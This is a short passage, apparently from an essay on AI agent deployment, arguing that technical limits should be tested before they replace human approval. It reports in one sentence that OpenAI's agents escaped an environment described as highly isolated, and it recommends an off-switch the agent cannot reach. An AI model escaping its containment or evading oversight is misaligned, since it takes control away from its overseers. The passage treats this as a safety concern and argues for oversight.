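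The practical disagreement is therefore about whether the limits will hold. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment the company had described as highly isolated. A deployer that wants to replace human approval with technical limits should first test those limits against an agent at least as capable as its own, and keep an off-switch the agent cannot reach.
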